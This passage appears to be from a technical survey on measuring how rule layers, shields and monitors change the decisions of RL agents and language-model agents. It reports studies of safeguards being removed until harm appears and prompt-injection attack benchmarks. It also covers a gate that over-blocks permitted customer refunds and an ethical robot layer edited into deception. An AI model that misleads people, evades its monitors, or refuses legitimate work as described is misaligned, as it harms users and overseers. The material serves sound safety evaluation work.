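*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) plots how often its shield intervened on post-shielded agents, which were fully trained before the shield was added. If a masked agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, rerunning its policy without the mask shows which action it would otherwise have chosen.

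When a policy chooses at random, with a set probability for each action, the count of changed decisions becomes an expected value. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) defines the masked policy by setting the probability of each forbidden action to zero and dividing the rest by Z, the total probability that the original policy gave to allowed actions. The chance that the unmasked policy picks a forbidden action is therefore 1 − Z. For example, outside a sleeping patient's room, the robot's policy might enter with probability 0.7, wait with probability 0.1 and call a nurse with probability 0.2. R1 rules out entering, so Z = 0.3, and the masked robot calls a nurse two times in three and waits one time in three. This door adds 1 − Z = 0.7 to the expected number of changed decisions, and the average of 1 − Z over all doors estimates the change rate.

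Comparing an action drawn from the unmasked policy with one drawn separately from the masked policy would be a mistake, because the log would include many changes that no rule caused. At a door where the rules allow all three actions, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, two separate draws differ 46% of the time (1 − 0.7² − 0.1² − 0.2²).

### The same rules with different proposers

*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) is a system for checking the plans that language models draft for a security operations centre, the team that responds to attacks on an organisation's computers. The study used 200 real incidents from one such centre in the financial sector. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each drafted two responses to every incident from a catalogue of five actions, one with the centre's rules in the prompt and one without, which made 800 plans.

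A deterministic program then checked every plan against four rules. Restoring a machine needs approval, and so does isolating one from the network. Evidence collection must come before restoration. If the incident data match a certain kind of remote-control attack, the plan must isolate the machine. The program repairs a plan by removing unapproved actions or inserting missing ones.

The rule layer changed 448 of the 800 plans, or 56%. A rate per action would be lower, since a plan can list several actions and counts as changed if the layer alters any of them. The layer only removed actions, 466 in total, of which 431 were restorations and 35 were isolations. The two approval rules thus accounted for every observed violation, and the other two rules never activated.

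The share of changed plans varied widely with the proposer:

| Model | Rules not in prompt | Rules in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

The incidents and the checking program were the same in all four cells of the table. Putting the rules in the prompt more than doubled the number of Claude's plans that broke them, and slightly reduced the number for GPT-5.2. Barbieri and colleagues do not claim to know why. These results mean that a jump in a deployed agent's change rate may come from a new prompt or model, even if the rule layer works as before.

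The models proposed 431 restorations, and the program removed all of them under its approval rule. The analysts' own records contained no restorations. On this set of incidents, a one-line filter that deleted every restoration would have made the same changes.

A changed decision isn't necessarily a better one. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a provably safe layer may classify a safe action as unsafe, though never the reverse, so some of its changes replace harmless actions. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with customer-service agents on a benchmark of airline, retail and telecom tasks. Before each call that would change a record, its gate searches for a sequence of further calls that could undo the change, scores the sequence by its weakest step, and blocks the original call if the score is too low.

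The gate blocked 1,745 decisions across six models. The largest group, 150 blocks, came from GPT-OSS-120B trying to process returns of delivered retail orders, which customers are often entitled to request. That model's average task score in retail fell from 0.455 to 0.213 with the gate on. Kang and colleagues say that the block log isn't enough to determine how many blocks were mistaken or how much harm they prevented, because nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or authorised.

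On the airline tasks the gate raised scores for four of the six models, but the content of the rules may not have caused the gains. Kang and colleagues reran one model with a stripped-down rule set under which no call could be undone, which made the gate close to a blanket refusal. The score rose by 0.087, against 0.080 with the full rules. Both versions would change many decisions, so a count of changed decisions alone would not show whether the content of the rules mattered.

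### A count of zero

Sometimes the layer changes no decisions. By the formula (1 − c)ⁿ from the previous section, the largest change rate c that leaves a 5% chance of this over n independent decisions is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if the hospital robot made 1,000 decisions without a change, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%. If those decisions concerned only 50 patients, and the robot behaves the same way each time it visits a patient, 50 is a better value for n and the bound rises to 6%.

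Even a tight bound doesn't show why the count is zero. The policy may have learned to wait outside sleeping patients' rooms, perhaps because it trained with the rules in force. The rules may never have applied, for example because everyone on the ward was awake. Or the fact extractor may report "awake" for every patient because a coat is covering the camera.

The firing log separates the well-behaved policy from the other two cases. If R1 fired at 300 doors and the robot proposed to wait at every one, the policy agrees with the rule. If R1 never fired, the log looks the same whether the patients were all awake or the camera was covered. To tell these apart, someone has to look at the patients, or ask a volunteer to lie in bed with closed eyes while the robot passes.

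*SOCpilot* reports several zero counts, which have different causes. Barbieri and colleagues passed the human analysts' recorded responses through the same program, and it changed none of the 200. The rule of thumb gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the rate of changes, and their own interval, which uses a different formula, reaches 1.9%. But the program had almost no chance to change anything, because the records contained no restorations and the study had no real approval logs from the centre. It instead took approval for the analysts' isolations from the table that translates recorded tasks into actions. The zero is therefore weak evidence that analysts comply more than models do.

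The two rules that never fired differ in how many chances they had to fire. The models proposed 431 restorations, and the plan collected evidence first every time, so the rule on the order of steps had 431 chances to fire but no violation to correct. By the 3/n bound, the violation rate is at most about 0.7%. The rule that requires isolation had no chances, because none of the 200 incidents matched its trigger. The bound can't be computed for that rule because n, the number of decisions where it could have mattered, is zero.

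Barbieri and colleagues separately checked that their program can carry out the repairs it never had to make. They wrote a larger set of 18 candidate rules and ran it over the same incidents, and 17 activated. The lack of repairs was therefore not due to an inability to insert or reorder steps, but the check doesn't measure how often the models would break such rules in practice.

### Replay and log-only operation

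An engineer can also count the decisions the layer would change without letting it act. In replay, she runs recorded decisions through the rule layer and compares its verdicts with what the agent did. In log-only operation, sometimes called shadow mode, the agent works live and the layer issues verdicts without enforcing them. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime system for language-model agents with an optional shadow mode that records what would have happened but can't change a decision. *POLAR* has an equivalent setting that writes to the log and never blocks.

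Replay suits deterministic rule layers, since the same input always produces the same verdict. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) checked this on 2,975 tool calls from 1,134 recorded runs. Its rule checker gave identical verdicts whether it examined the finished runs or simulated a check before each call. Both checks used recorded runs, so the agreement shows that the checker is consistent but not what an agent would do after a block. Replay can also miss delays, such as a shield that finishes computing too late, and facts missing from the log.

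Replay is especially useful for comparing versions of a layer. Sequeira and Iqbal replayed fixed runs so that chance variation between runs wouldn't mix with the effect of a changed design. Kang and colleagues used replay to test the threshold score below which their gate blocks a call. They had set this threshold at 0.80. For 996 logged decisions, they checked whether at least one candidate sequence for undoing the call would still pass at other thresholds. Raising the threshold to 0.85 cut the share of decisions with a passing sequence from 36.6% to 17.6% for airline tasks and left it at 100% for retail tasks. At 0.90, the retail share dropped to 48.9%. Kang and colleagues caution that these shares don't predict how many tasks an agent would complete at each threshold.

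Both methods leave out the agent's reaction to being blocked. In the earlier example of room 12, replaying the run recorded without the layer would find one changed decision, while the live run had three. For an agent that gives up after a refusal, the replay would count too many, because the recording would contain later forbidden actions that the agent never proposes in the live run. The number of changes per run can therefore be too low or too high. The share of runs with at least one change is more dependable, because the live run and the recording differ only by chance before the first block.

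Log-only operation tests the agent under live conditions, including real delays and the current mix of patients. Unlike in replay, however, the robot actually enters the rooms, and over the 1,000 decisions it would do so 60 times against the rules. That might be tolerable for a week with a nurse walking beside it, but it wouldn't be for an agent that can transfer money.

### Rules that a keyword list could match

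A layer can change many decisions even if the sophistication of its rules makes little difference. An engineer can test this by replaying the same decisions through a simpler layer and counting the verdicts that differ. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for such a comparison in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, where they replayed recorded runs from two collections of attacks on language-model agents. AgentDojo contains prompt injections against agents that handle tasks such as banking and email, and STAC contains 483 chains of individually harmless calls that lead to a harmful one.

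The rules are written in a temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must have happened before an action and how recently. Five general rules each require earlier approval for a risky type of action, such as deleting data, moving money or sending information out. On STAC, the rules fired on the final harmful step in 71.8% of chains (347). On AgentDojo, they fired in 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o (70.1%), but also in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%).

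Kekatos and colleagues state that a keyword rule set would reach the same verdicts on these collections. None of the 6,899 recorded AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o contains an approval, so the clause "unless someone approved it" never takes effect. The verdict then depends only on the type of action, which the researchers identify from words in the tool's name, such as "delete" or "send_money". In STAC, six chains record an approval, so a keyword list could differ from the formal rules on at most those six. One of the five rules, on switching off protections, never fired on AgentDojo because the agents there have no tool for doing so.

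The finding doesn't extend to the study's more specific rules, which depend on the history of the run. One flags a transfer only if the payee has never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data, whereas a list of keywords would treat payments to a known supplier and to a stranger alike. For GPT-4o on the banking tasks, this rule flagged 24% of harmless runs, against 44% for the general rule on moving money, but it detected only 70.0% of successful attacks, against 79.2%. That comparison had only 25 harmless runs, so the study also pooled 700 harmless runs from all the models in the collection. In the only 75 runs where the two rules disagreed, the specific rule avoided a false alarm that the general rule raised.

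The study never reran the agents, so its 29.3% is the share of harmless runs in which the rules would have blocked an action. Some of those agents might have found another way to finish the task. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules too imprecise to block actions and see them as a way to pick out cases for human review.

They also looked for recordings that contain approvals. In AgentDojo the user speaks only once, at the start, so cannot approve a proposed action later. In τ-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service conversations, the user gives permission before the agent changes a record in 1,039 of 1,980 recordings. The approval clause could make a difference there, but τ-bench has no labelled attacks on which to measure detection.

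## Removing one rule at a time

A count of changed decisions doesn't show which rule caused them. To find that out, an engineer can delete a single rule, leave the rest of the layer in place and replay the same decisions. Let R∖k be the rule layer without rule k. For an observation x with proposal p, the deletion makes a difference if

G(p, R∖k(F(x))) ≠ G(p, R(F(x))).

The proposal, the facts and the gate are the same with and without the rule, so only its removal can explain a different decision. The engineer can use this to check an explanation the robot gives. Suppose it waits outside a room and its screen reads "patient asleep". She deletes R1 and replays the decision. If the robot now goes in, R1 was keeping it out. If it still waits, something else was enough to keep it out.

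Each constraint in Arkin's governor has an "active" field, so an engineer can easily switch off a single rule. Removing a rule from a shield takes more work, because the engineer has to remove a clause from the specification and compute the shield again.

### Three doors

The table shows the verdict on entering three of the hospital robot's doors, with the full rule set and with various rules deleted. The policy proposes entering in every case.

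| Facts at the door | All rules | Without R1 | Without R2 | Without R3 | Without R1 and R3 | Without R2 and R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| asleep, urgent, sign | forbid | forbid | forbid | allow | allow | forbid |
| asleep, urgent | allow | allow | forbid | allow | allow | forbid |
| asleep, sign | forbid | forbid | forbid | forbid | allow | forbid |

When all three facts hold, R3 is the only rule whose deletion lets the robot in. The patient is still asleep and R1 still fires, but without R3 nothing defeats R2, so R2 overrides R1. If the engineer also deletes R2, nothing overrides R1 and the robot waits again. The effect of removing a rule therefore depends on which others remain.

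When the patient is asleep and the medicine is urgent, R2 overrides R1 and the robot goes in. Deleting R2 lets R1 apply, so the robot stays outside. Switching off the whole layer would not change the decision, because the robot also goes in when it has no rules.

When the robot is at a sleeping patient's door with an isolation sign, deleting either R1 or R3 alone doesn't change its decision. If both were deleted, it would walk into the isolation room and wake the patient. An engineer who tried only single deletions might wrongly conclude that neither rule matters here.

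### Where the exception is written

Logicians call the return of a defeated argument reinstatement, and they disagree about when it should happen. Prakken, in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, discusses three arguments about a bird called Tweety: it flies because it is a bird, it doesn't fly because it is a penguin, and it flies because it is a magic penguin. R1, R2 and R3 have the same structure as these arguments when all three facts hold. R3 defeats R2, so R1's argument for waiting stands again, and a log might list both R1 and R3 as reasons.

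John Horty, whose papers Prakken is answering, objects that Tweety flies because it is a magic penguin, not because it is a bird. The deletion test supports Horty's view in the robot's case, since only deleting R3 changes the decision. Prakken accepts Horty's verdict on Tweety but thinks the problem is how the rules are written. In his view, an exception should sometimes switch the general rule off for good, and the rule set should then say so explicitly. In other cases reasons only outweigh each other, and an outweighed reason can apply again. In his example from sentencing, up to six years in prison is acceptable for theft, more than three years is not acceptable for theft out of poverty, and only more than four is acceptable for theft during riots. He thinks a poor person who steals during a riot should get between four and six years. The general rule still sets the upper limit, so deleting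 it would change the acceptable range.

The result of a deletion test depends on how the rules are written, so two layers that always act alike can give different results. Suppose the engineers had written R1 as "forbid entry if the patient is asleep and the order is not urgent" and kept R2 and R3 as they were. The robot would behave the same way at all eight kinds of door, but deleting R2 would no longer keep it away from a sleeping patient who needs urgent medicine, because R1 now contains the exception. Similarly, *Representation results for defeasible logic* gives a transformation that removes every ranking from a rule set and uses extra rules to do the same job. Deleting a line before the transformation is a different edit from deleting one after it. A claim that "removing R2 made no difference" therefore applies to the version of the rules that was tested.

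### Rules that back each other up

R1 may have played a part in the decision at the isolation room even if deleting it changes nothing there. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, illustrate this with an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single voter made the difference, yet the votes clearly caused the win. They define a voter's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other votes that must change before that vote becomes decisive. At 11–0, five others must switch sides first, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. At 6–5, each of the winner's six voters has a responsibility of 1.

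If a sleeping patient's door has an isolation sign, the engineer has to remove one other rule before R1 becomes decisive, so R1 and R3 each have a responsibility of 1/2. Without the sign, R1's responsibility is 1.

The same definition helps when an engine stops at the first prohibition it finds. If it checks R1 before R3, the log will cite only R1, though R3 would also have forbidden entry. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first, but Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers hadn't. Suzy's throw has a responsibility of 1/2 and Billy's has 0. By this measure, R1 caused the robot to wait, even though the robot would still stay outside without R1.

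*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) measures how much testers can miss by deleting one safeguard at a time. Liu and Long gave a language-model agent four written safeguards against using another person's login details, and recorded how often it misused them under all 16 combinations of safeguards. Because the safeguards were sentences in the agent's instructions, which a model may or may not follow, the results were rates of harm rather than fixed outcomes. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either of two safeguards was enough on its own to keep misuse at or below 5%. Deletions that left the agent protected in this sense produced new harm in only 1.6% of paired test runs, compared with 42.2% for deletions that left it unprotected.

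So and colleagues define the margin of a set of safeguards as the smallest number of safeguards that must be removed to expose the harm. The full set had a margin of 2. For the robot at the sleeping patient's door, the margin is 2 with the isolation sign and 1 without it.

They also tested a process that judges each deletion by its own visible effect. In each round, the process proposed deleting one random safeguard and accepted the deletion if the agent then solved more tasks in a small batch. Five of six runs ended with an unprotected agent, and four of those agents had no safeguards left. A stricter process, which also checked for new harm, still accepted three deletions in one run. The resulting agent misused login details in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek and in 57.5% with a weaker model, Qwen3-30B.

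Symbolic rules have the same problem when the facts change. On an isolation ward with a sign on every door, deleting R1 changes no decisions. If the hospital deletes it for that reason and then moves the robot to a general ward, the robot will wake people up.

### The cost of trying combinations

With n rules, there are n single deletions and n(n − 1)/2 pairs of rules to delete. The robot has three rules, so there are three of each. Twenty rules give 190 pairs, and 113 rules give 6,328. If replaying one decision takes a millisecond, replaying 1,000 decisions for each of those pairs takes less than two hours. Running the robot live for one night per pair would take about 17 years.

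Removing rules in pairs may not be enough either. If the hospital added a rule against entering during an examination, three rules could forbid entry through the same door, and the robot would go in only if all three were deleted. Testing every combination of n rules takes 2ⁿ versions of the layer. This was feasible for So and colleagues, who had four safeguards, but it would be impossible with 113.

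The firing log can greatly reduce the work. The robot's rules depend only on the extracted facts, so deleting a rule that didn't fire can't change the verdict. In the earlier example of 1,000 door decisions, no rule fired in 600, so the engineer can skip those. For each of the other 400, she only needs to test combinations of the rules that fired. She has to be more careful if one rule's conclusion feeds another rule's conditions, because deleting a rule can then make a new one fire.

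### Removing whole components

Researchers often remove a component or a group of rules rather than a single rule. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) did this for a system that governs robots. The full system had an interception rate of 97.2%. The rate fell to 50.9% without the component that decides which capabilities to admit, and to 56.7% without the policy guard. If only these two components intercept anything, both would have caught about 10% of cases (50.9 + 56.7 − 97.2 = 10.4), and most interceptions would have come from one component or the other, not both.

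Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, tested a monitor that checks a language-model agent's plan before any tool runs. The monitor can allow the plan, block it, ask the user to confirm it or send it back for revision. It combines nine fixed rules, an inspector that looks for items such as passwords and sensitive file paths in the plan's inputs, and a learned risk score. The researchers tried every combination of the three on 128 synthetic plans, of which 103 were unsafe. The F1 score in the table combines the share of unsafe plans caught with the share of flagged plans that were unsafe, and a perfect score is 1.

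| Version | Unsafe plans caught | F1 | Correct response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 94.2% | 0.949 | 64.1% |
| Without the rules | 56.3% | 0.721 | 39.8% |
| Without the learned score | 94.2% | 0.949 | 36.7% |
| Without the inspector | 94.2% | 0.949 | 64.1% |
| Learned score only | 37.9% | 0.549 | 19.5% |

The rules did most of the detection. With the rules in place, the learned score caught no extra unsafe plans, but it mostly determined the severity of the response. It moved 35 of the 128 plans from "confirm" to "block", correctly every time, which accounts for the 27.3-point gain in the last column.

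When the rules are removed, adding the inspector to the learned score raises the share of unsafe plans caught from 37.9% to 56.3%. Removing the inspector while the rules were on did not change the totals because the rules also catch the plans it would catch, just as R3 catches those that R1 would.

Some of the figures in *NEXUS* are inconsistent. The monitor caught 97 of the 103 unsafe plans and wrongly flagged one safe plan, which gives an F1 of about 0.965, not the reported 0.949. That gap is too small to affect the comparison. The breakdown by category has a larger problem. On 19 plans involving sensitive data, it lists an F1 of 0.273 for the rules alone and 1 with the inspector added. An F1 of 0.273 would mean the rules missed about 16 of the 19, but according to the totals they missed only six unsafe plans across all categories.

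Hossain and colleagues also retrained several classifiers on features of the plans. A plain logistic regression matched the monitor's F1, and a random forest that also used the inspector's findings reached 0.970. So the rules were essential to this monitor, but a learned detector could have replaced them on these plans, which came from nine templates.

That experiment removed all nine rules at once. The best evidence in *NEXUS* for a single rule comes from one that requires the user to confirm any grant of permanent access. For example, a smart lock might give a guest permanent entry when the user wanted to let him in for an hour. Adding the rule raised F1 on smart-home records from 0.462 to 0.518, but there were only 30 such records.

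*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compares three versions of one security policy for agents' tools: logical rules, ordinary program code, and a prompt for a language model. All three received the same facts and judged all 20 test scenarios correctly. Ravindran and Deochake point out that they designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect scores show little more than that the versions match the specification.

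They then removed the explicit rules, the table of risky combinations and the fixed list of reasons from the prompt, but kept the facts. The model got 15 of the 20 scenarios right, with four wrong denials and one wrong permission. The reported scores imply that 14 scenarios called for a denial and six for permission, so the model refused four of the six it should have allowed. A program that refused everything would have got 14 right.

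The program-code version failed in the opposite direction. After Ravindran and Deochake removed its rules about combinations of steps, such as reading database records and then updating an outside service, it wrongly permitted four multi-step workflows. When they also removed some exceptions and the rules that carry a block from one step to the rest of a workflow, it made six wrong permissions and two wrong denials. Deleting exceptions would be expected to cause wrong denials, just as deleting R2 makes the robot stricter. Neither experiment removed any of the logical rules, so the results don't measure how much any of those rules contributes.

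Deleting a rule from a prompt is also less reliable than deleting it from a symbolic layer. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) gave language models a list of rules and some content that broke at least one of them. They then deleted only the broken rules, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply custom rules, did so in 36%. Li and colleagues think the models were relying partly on general ideas of what is harmful. In a symbolic layer, a deleted rule has no influence, and if the verdict stays the same, the log records which other rule produced it.

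### Editing a rule

An engineer can also change a rule and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Software testers call this mutation testing. They introduce one small fault at a time and check whether their tests detect it. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) describes edits for access-control rules, such as turning a permission into a prohibition or the reverse. *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) generated 2,279 altered rules from 113 medical rules, about 20 for each original, by applying eight kinds of edit one at a time at every possible place.

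Editing a rule can show that the layer uses it even when deleting it changes nothing. If the patient is awake and the order is urgent, the robot may enter with or without R2, so deleting R2 has no effect. Turning R2 into a prohibition keeps the robot out, which shows that the layer checks R2's condition and acts on its conclusion. This doesn't measure how much the original R2 contributed, because the edited rule does something different.

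In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) edited one line of a robot's rule layer and got three very different behaviours. They used two 60-centimetre humanoid robots in a small arena with two buttons, one correct and one incorrect. One robot stood in for a human who didn't know which button was correct. The other robot knew, and had an "ethical layer" that ran about once a second. The layer considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. For each action, it predicted where both robots would end up and scored the result.

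The score for each robot depends on d, its predicted final distance in metres from the incorrect button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

A robot standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one a metre away scores almost 1. The edited line determines how the layer combines the "human's" score, q_h, with the assistant's own, q_e. The layer then enforces the action with the highest total if the highest and lowest totals differ by more than 0.2.

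| Total score | What the assistant did |
|---|---|
| q_h | Pointed out the correct button if the "human" was heading for the wrong one, and otherwise left it alone |
| q_e | Went to the correct button itself, whatever the "human" did |
| −q_h | Pointed to the wrong button if the "human" was heading for the correct one, and otherwise left it alone |

Everything else in the code was the same, including the predictions, so the edited line explains the differences. Switching off the whole layer wouldn't have shown this. The assistant had no goal of its own and started each trial standing still, so without the layer it would presumably not have moved. The layer produced both the helpful and the harmful behaviour, and both needed its ability to predict what the "human" would do. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building ethical robots also makes it easier to build unethical ones. They think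 engineering can't prevent the misuse of robots, and that preventing it requires governance backed by legislation.

The experiment was small, with three repetitions of each condition, and the "human" was a machine programmed to go wherever the assistant pointed. A real person might stop trusting an assistant that kept pointing to the wrong button.

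## Agents trained with the rule layer in place

The tests described so far change the rules around an agent whose policy is already finished. Many agents learn with their rules in force, so the rules have shaped the policy before the test. An on/off test or a count of changed decisions is then easy to misread.

Suppose the hospital changes the robot's rewards so that it earns 10 points for a delivery, loses 1 for each wait and loses 50 for waking a patient. A robot that trains without the rule layer will wake some patients, lose 50 points each time and learn to wait outside their rooms. A robot that trains behind a mask can't enter a sleeping patient's room, so it never loses the 50 points. It has only entered the rooms of patients who were awake, where it earned 10. Its neural network will probably give "enter" a high value at a sleeping patient's door too, because nothing in training corrected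 that estimate.

Both robots behave well with the rule layer on. When the engineer switches it off, the robot that trained with the layer in place walks in on sleeping patients. A robot that had never had a rule layer would have made very few of those entries, so the engineer would overstate the rules' effect if she credited them with preventing all of them.

If the engineers also subtract points during training whenever the robot proposes a forbidden action, it may learn to propose waiting instead. The layer then changes no decisions, and switching it off makes no difference. Both tests make the rules look unused, although the robot learned to wait because of them.

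Masks also make changed decisions harder to count. A policy trained with a mask has never tried the forbidden actions, so its values for them are guesses. Rerunning it without the mask therefore gives an unreliable count of changed decisions, because the count depends on those guesses.

### Two ways to train and two ways to run

The engineer can separate these effects by training two agents, one with the layer and one without, and running each of them both ways. Everything else should match, including the rewards and the amount of training. Let W(t, r) be the agent's score, such as its number of wins, where t is 1 if the agent trained with the layer and r is 1 if it runs with the layer. Three comparisons matter most:

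- W(0,1) − W(0,0) is what the layer adds to an agent that learned without it.
- W(1,0) − W(0,0) is what training with the layer did to the agent's own policy.
- [W(1,1) − W(1,0)] − [W(0,1) − W(0,0)] is how much more the layer-trained agent loses when the layer goes. A positive value means that the agent depends on the layer. A negative value suggests that it has absorbed the rules.

The design needs a second training run, which can be expensive, but the layer itself adds little work. For instance, Pranger and Könighofer's tool computes the risk of every action once, before training. It then applies the shield through an environment wrapper that an engineer can include or leave out at either stage.

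### The Snake experiment

Könighofer and colleagues reported results for all four cells in their 2022 study of shields that compute while the agent moves. They used a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first, or by cutting the other snake off and making it crash. While the agent's snake travels along a corridor, the shield calculates the collision risk of each possible turn at the next crossing and blocks the turns that are too risky.

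The agent trained for 270,000 steps using deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the Q-values. It earned 10 points for an apple and 100 for a win, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. These rewards encourage the risky tactic of cutting off the other snake.

One agent trained without a shield, and another trained with a shield that blocked any turn with a risk above 1%. Two more trained with what Könighofer and colleagues call an informed shield, which also subtracts 100 points for each action it blocks. The threshold was 1% for one of these agents and 50% for the other. Each of the four agents then played 1,000 games with the 1% shield and 1,000 without a shield.

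| Training | Wins with shield | Wins without shield | Wins lost by removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 | 43 |
| Shield (1%) | 906 | 698 | 208 |
| Shield with penalties (1%) | 919 | 776 | 143 |
| Shield with penalties (50%) | 925 | 741 | 184 |

With the shield on, the four agents won between 906 and 925 games. Two samples of 1,000 games from the same agent could easily differ by that much, so shielded games alone would not reveal an effect of the training method. With the shield off, the agent trained with a plain shield won 172 fewer games than the one trained without a shield.

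The shield's measured effect was 36, 43 or 208 wins, depending on the comparison. A system that never had a shield won 870 games and one that always had a shield won 906, a difference of 36. Adding the shield to an agent that had learned to avoid collisions by itself gained 43 wins, with a 95% interval of about 16 to 70. Removing the shield from the agent that had trained with it reduced its wins by 208. An engineer who ran only this last test would overstate the shield's contribution nearly fivefold, because 165 of the 208 wins come from the agent's dependence on the shield.

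Könighofer and colleagues' explanation for this dependence is the same as the one for the hospital robot's. The shield blocks every unsafe action, so the agent never receives a negative reward for it, and the action can look like a safe alternative. They add that an agent can learn safety from its rewards only if the rewards cover all the relevant dangers. The hospital's original reward scheme did not account for sleep, so training without the layer would not have taught that robot to wait either.

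At the 1% threshold, the penalties for blocked actions recovered only 78 of the 172 lost wins. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too early. It punishes a turn that could lead to a crash some steps later, and the agent may struggle to connect that turn with the danger. A more cautious agent, which earned more for apples and nothing for cutting the other snake off, had significantly fewer collisions when it trained with penalties and the strict 1% shield. How well penalties replace experience therefore seems to depend on the task.

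The table has one result for each training method, so it doesn't show how much agents trained the same way would differ. All three shield-trained agents lost far more than the unshielded one, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain, but the figure of 165 is less so. The agent trained at the 50% threshold ran with a stricter shield than it had trained with, so its "on" result doesn't reflect its training conditions.

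An earlier and simpler Snake experiment in the same study shows why all four cells need reporting. An agent trained with the shield won 96 of 100 games, and one trained without it won 54. The shield reportedly stayed in place during the test, but it is not entirely clear whether this applied to both agents. If it did, the 42 extra wins come from better training. If only the shield-trained agent had the shield during the test, the extra wins combine the effects of training and of the shield during the game.

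### Shields added after training

In Snake, an agent that trained without the shield did just as well once it had one. This doesn't hold everywhere. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* compares agents that trained with a shield to finished agents that received one later. In one of its tasks, a car must follow another as closely as possible without crashing. Often several safe actions could replace an unsafe one, and the study tried four ways of choosing among them:

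| How the shield chose the replacement | Average interventions | Cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 13.50 | 11,371 |
| To minimize interventions | 11.43 | 11,791 |
| To minimize cost | 17.43 | 10,768 |
| By the agent's own Q-values | 14.55 | 11,493 |
| (agent trained with the shield) | not applicable | 6,912 |

The first four rows use the same trained agent and the same set of safe actions, but the number of interventions varies by half. The replacement action determines where the car is at the next decision, and so how soon the shield has to intervene again. The method with the most interventions also had the lowest cost of the four, probably because it kept the car closer to the limit of what was safe. An intervention count therefore depends on the agent, the shield and the gate together, so a higher count doesn't mean that the agent drives worse.

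The agent that trained with the shield had a cost 39% below that of the random method. It had learned to drive as well as it could within the shield's limits, whereas the others had learned a strategy that the shield then kept interrupting. Adding a rule layer to a finished agent can therefore make the rules seem to harm performance more than they need to. The shield-trained agent has no intervention count because it chose only from safe actions.

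Some agents in the same study had learned to behave so well that they rarely tested their shields. To check the shields, the researchers connected them to an agent that picked actions at random and ran it for a million episodes. If a hospital's trained robot never proposes a forbidden entry, the hospital could run a random agent in a simulator to check whether the rule layer still blocks one.

### Fading the shield out

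Engineers sometimes want an agent that can work without its shield, for instance because the shield is overcautious. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, using six grid-world tasks where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In one, it must escape a maze of hidden traps. The agents trained for 5,000 episodes, and some had their shield removed after the first 1,000.

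Carr and colleagues expected an agent to rely too heavily on a shield that they switched off suddenly, so they also tried fading it out by lowering the probability p that it applies from 1 to 0. When p is 0.9, about one forbidden choice in ten goes through, and the agent receives the bad reward that follows. It can learn from these mistakes while the shield still blocks most forbidden choices.

An episode could contain at most one violation. The table shows the averages over the six tasks:

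| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out | 27 | 5 |

The agent that lost its shield suddenly must have committed all 1,867 of its violations in the last 4,000 episodes, so nearly half of those episodes ended in a violation. Fading the shield out almost eliminated violations, with 27 during learning and 5 afterwards. The shield was still partly in force for some of the learning period, so the 5 later violations are better evidence of what the agent had learned.

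Even the agent that suddenly lost its shield ended up with half as many violations as the agent that never had one. In Snake, the shield-trained agents did worse than the unshielded one when they had to play without a shield. The main reason for the difference is probably that Carr and colleagues' agents kept learning after they lost their shields, whereas the Snake agents did not. The grid-world tasks also give rewards very rarely, which makes early protection valuable. In the maze, an agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps, but with a shield it reaches the exit after about 47 and learns that the exit earns a reward.

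Fading out the rule layer can only teach an agent to avoid actions that go wrong fairly often. In one of the tasks, the shield blocked moves that were very unlikely to cause a collision, so agents that made those moves were rarely penalized. If only one sleeping patient in a hundred wakes when the hospital robot comes in, the robot loses an average of half a point per entry, which is less than it loses by waiting once. A robot whose rule layer faded out would learn to ignore R1. Carr and colleagues recommend removing shields where a violation would be unfortunate but not safety-critical.

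### Rules that act only through rewards

A rule layer can also be used only during training. In 2022, for example, Neufeld used a theorem prover to penalize forbidden actions as an agent trained. The size of the penalty doesn't matter, because doubling it doubles every policy's total penalty and so leaves the policies ranked in the same order by that total.

Neufeld balanced the rules against the game score in two ways. One method adds the Q-value for the score to a weighted Q-value for compliance. The other considers only the actions with the best compliance value and uses the score to choose among them. In a small version of Pac-Man with one ghost, both methods produced the same policy.

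The rules reached the ban on eating the ghost indirectly. Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. Neufeld trained agents for 9,000 games with and without the penalties, then tested each for 1,000 games with and without a supervisor that blocked forbidden moves. This is also a two-by-two design:

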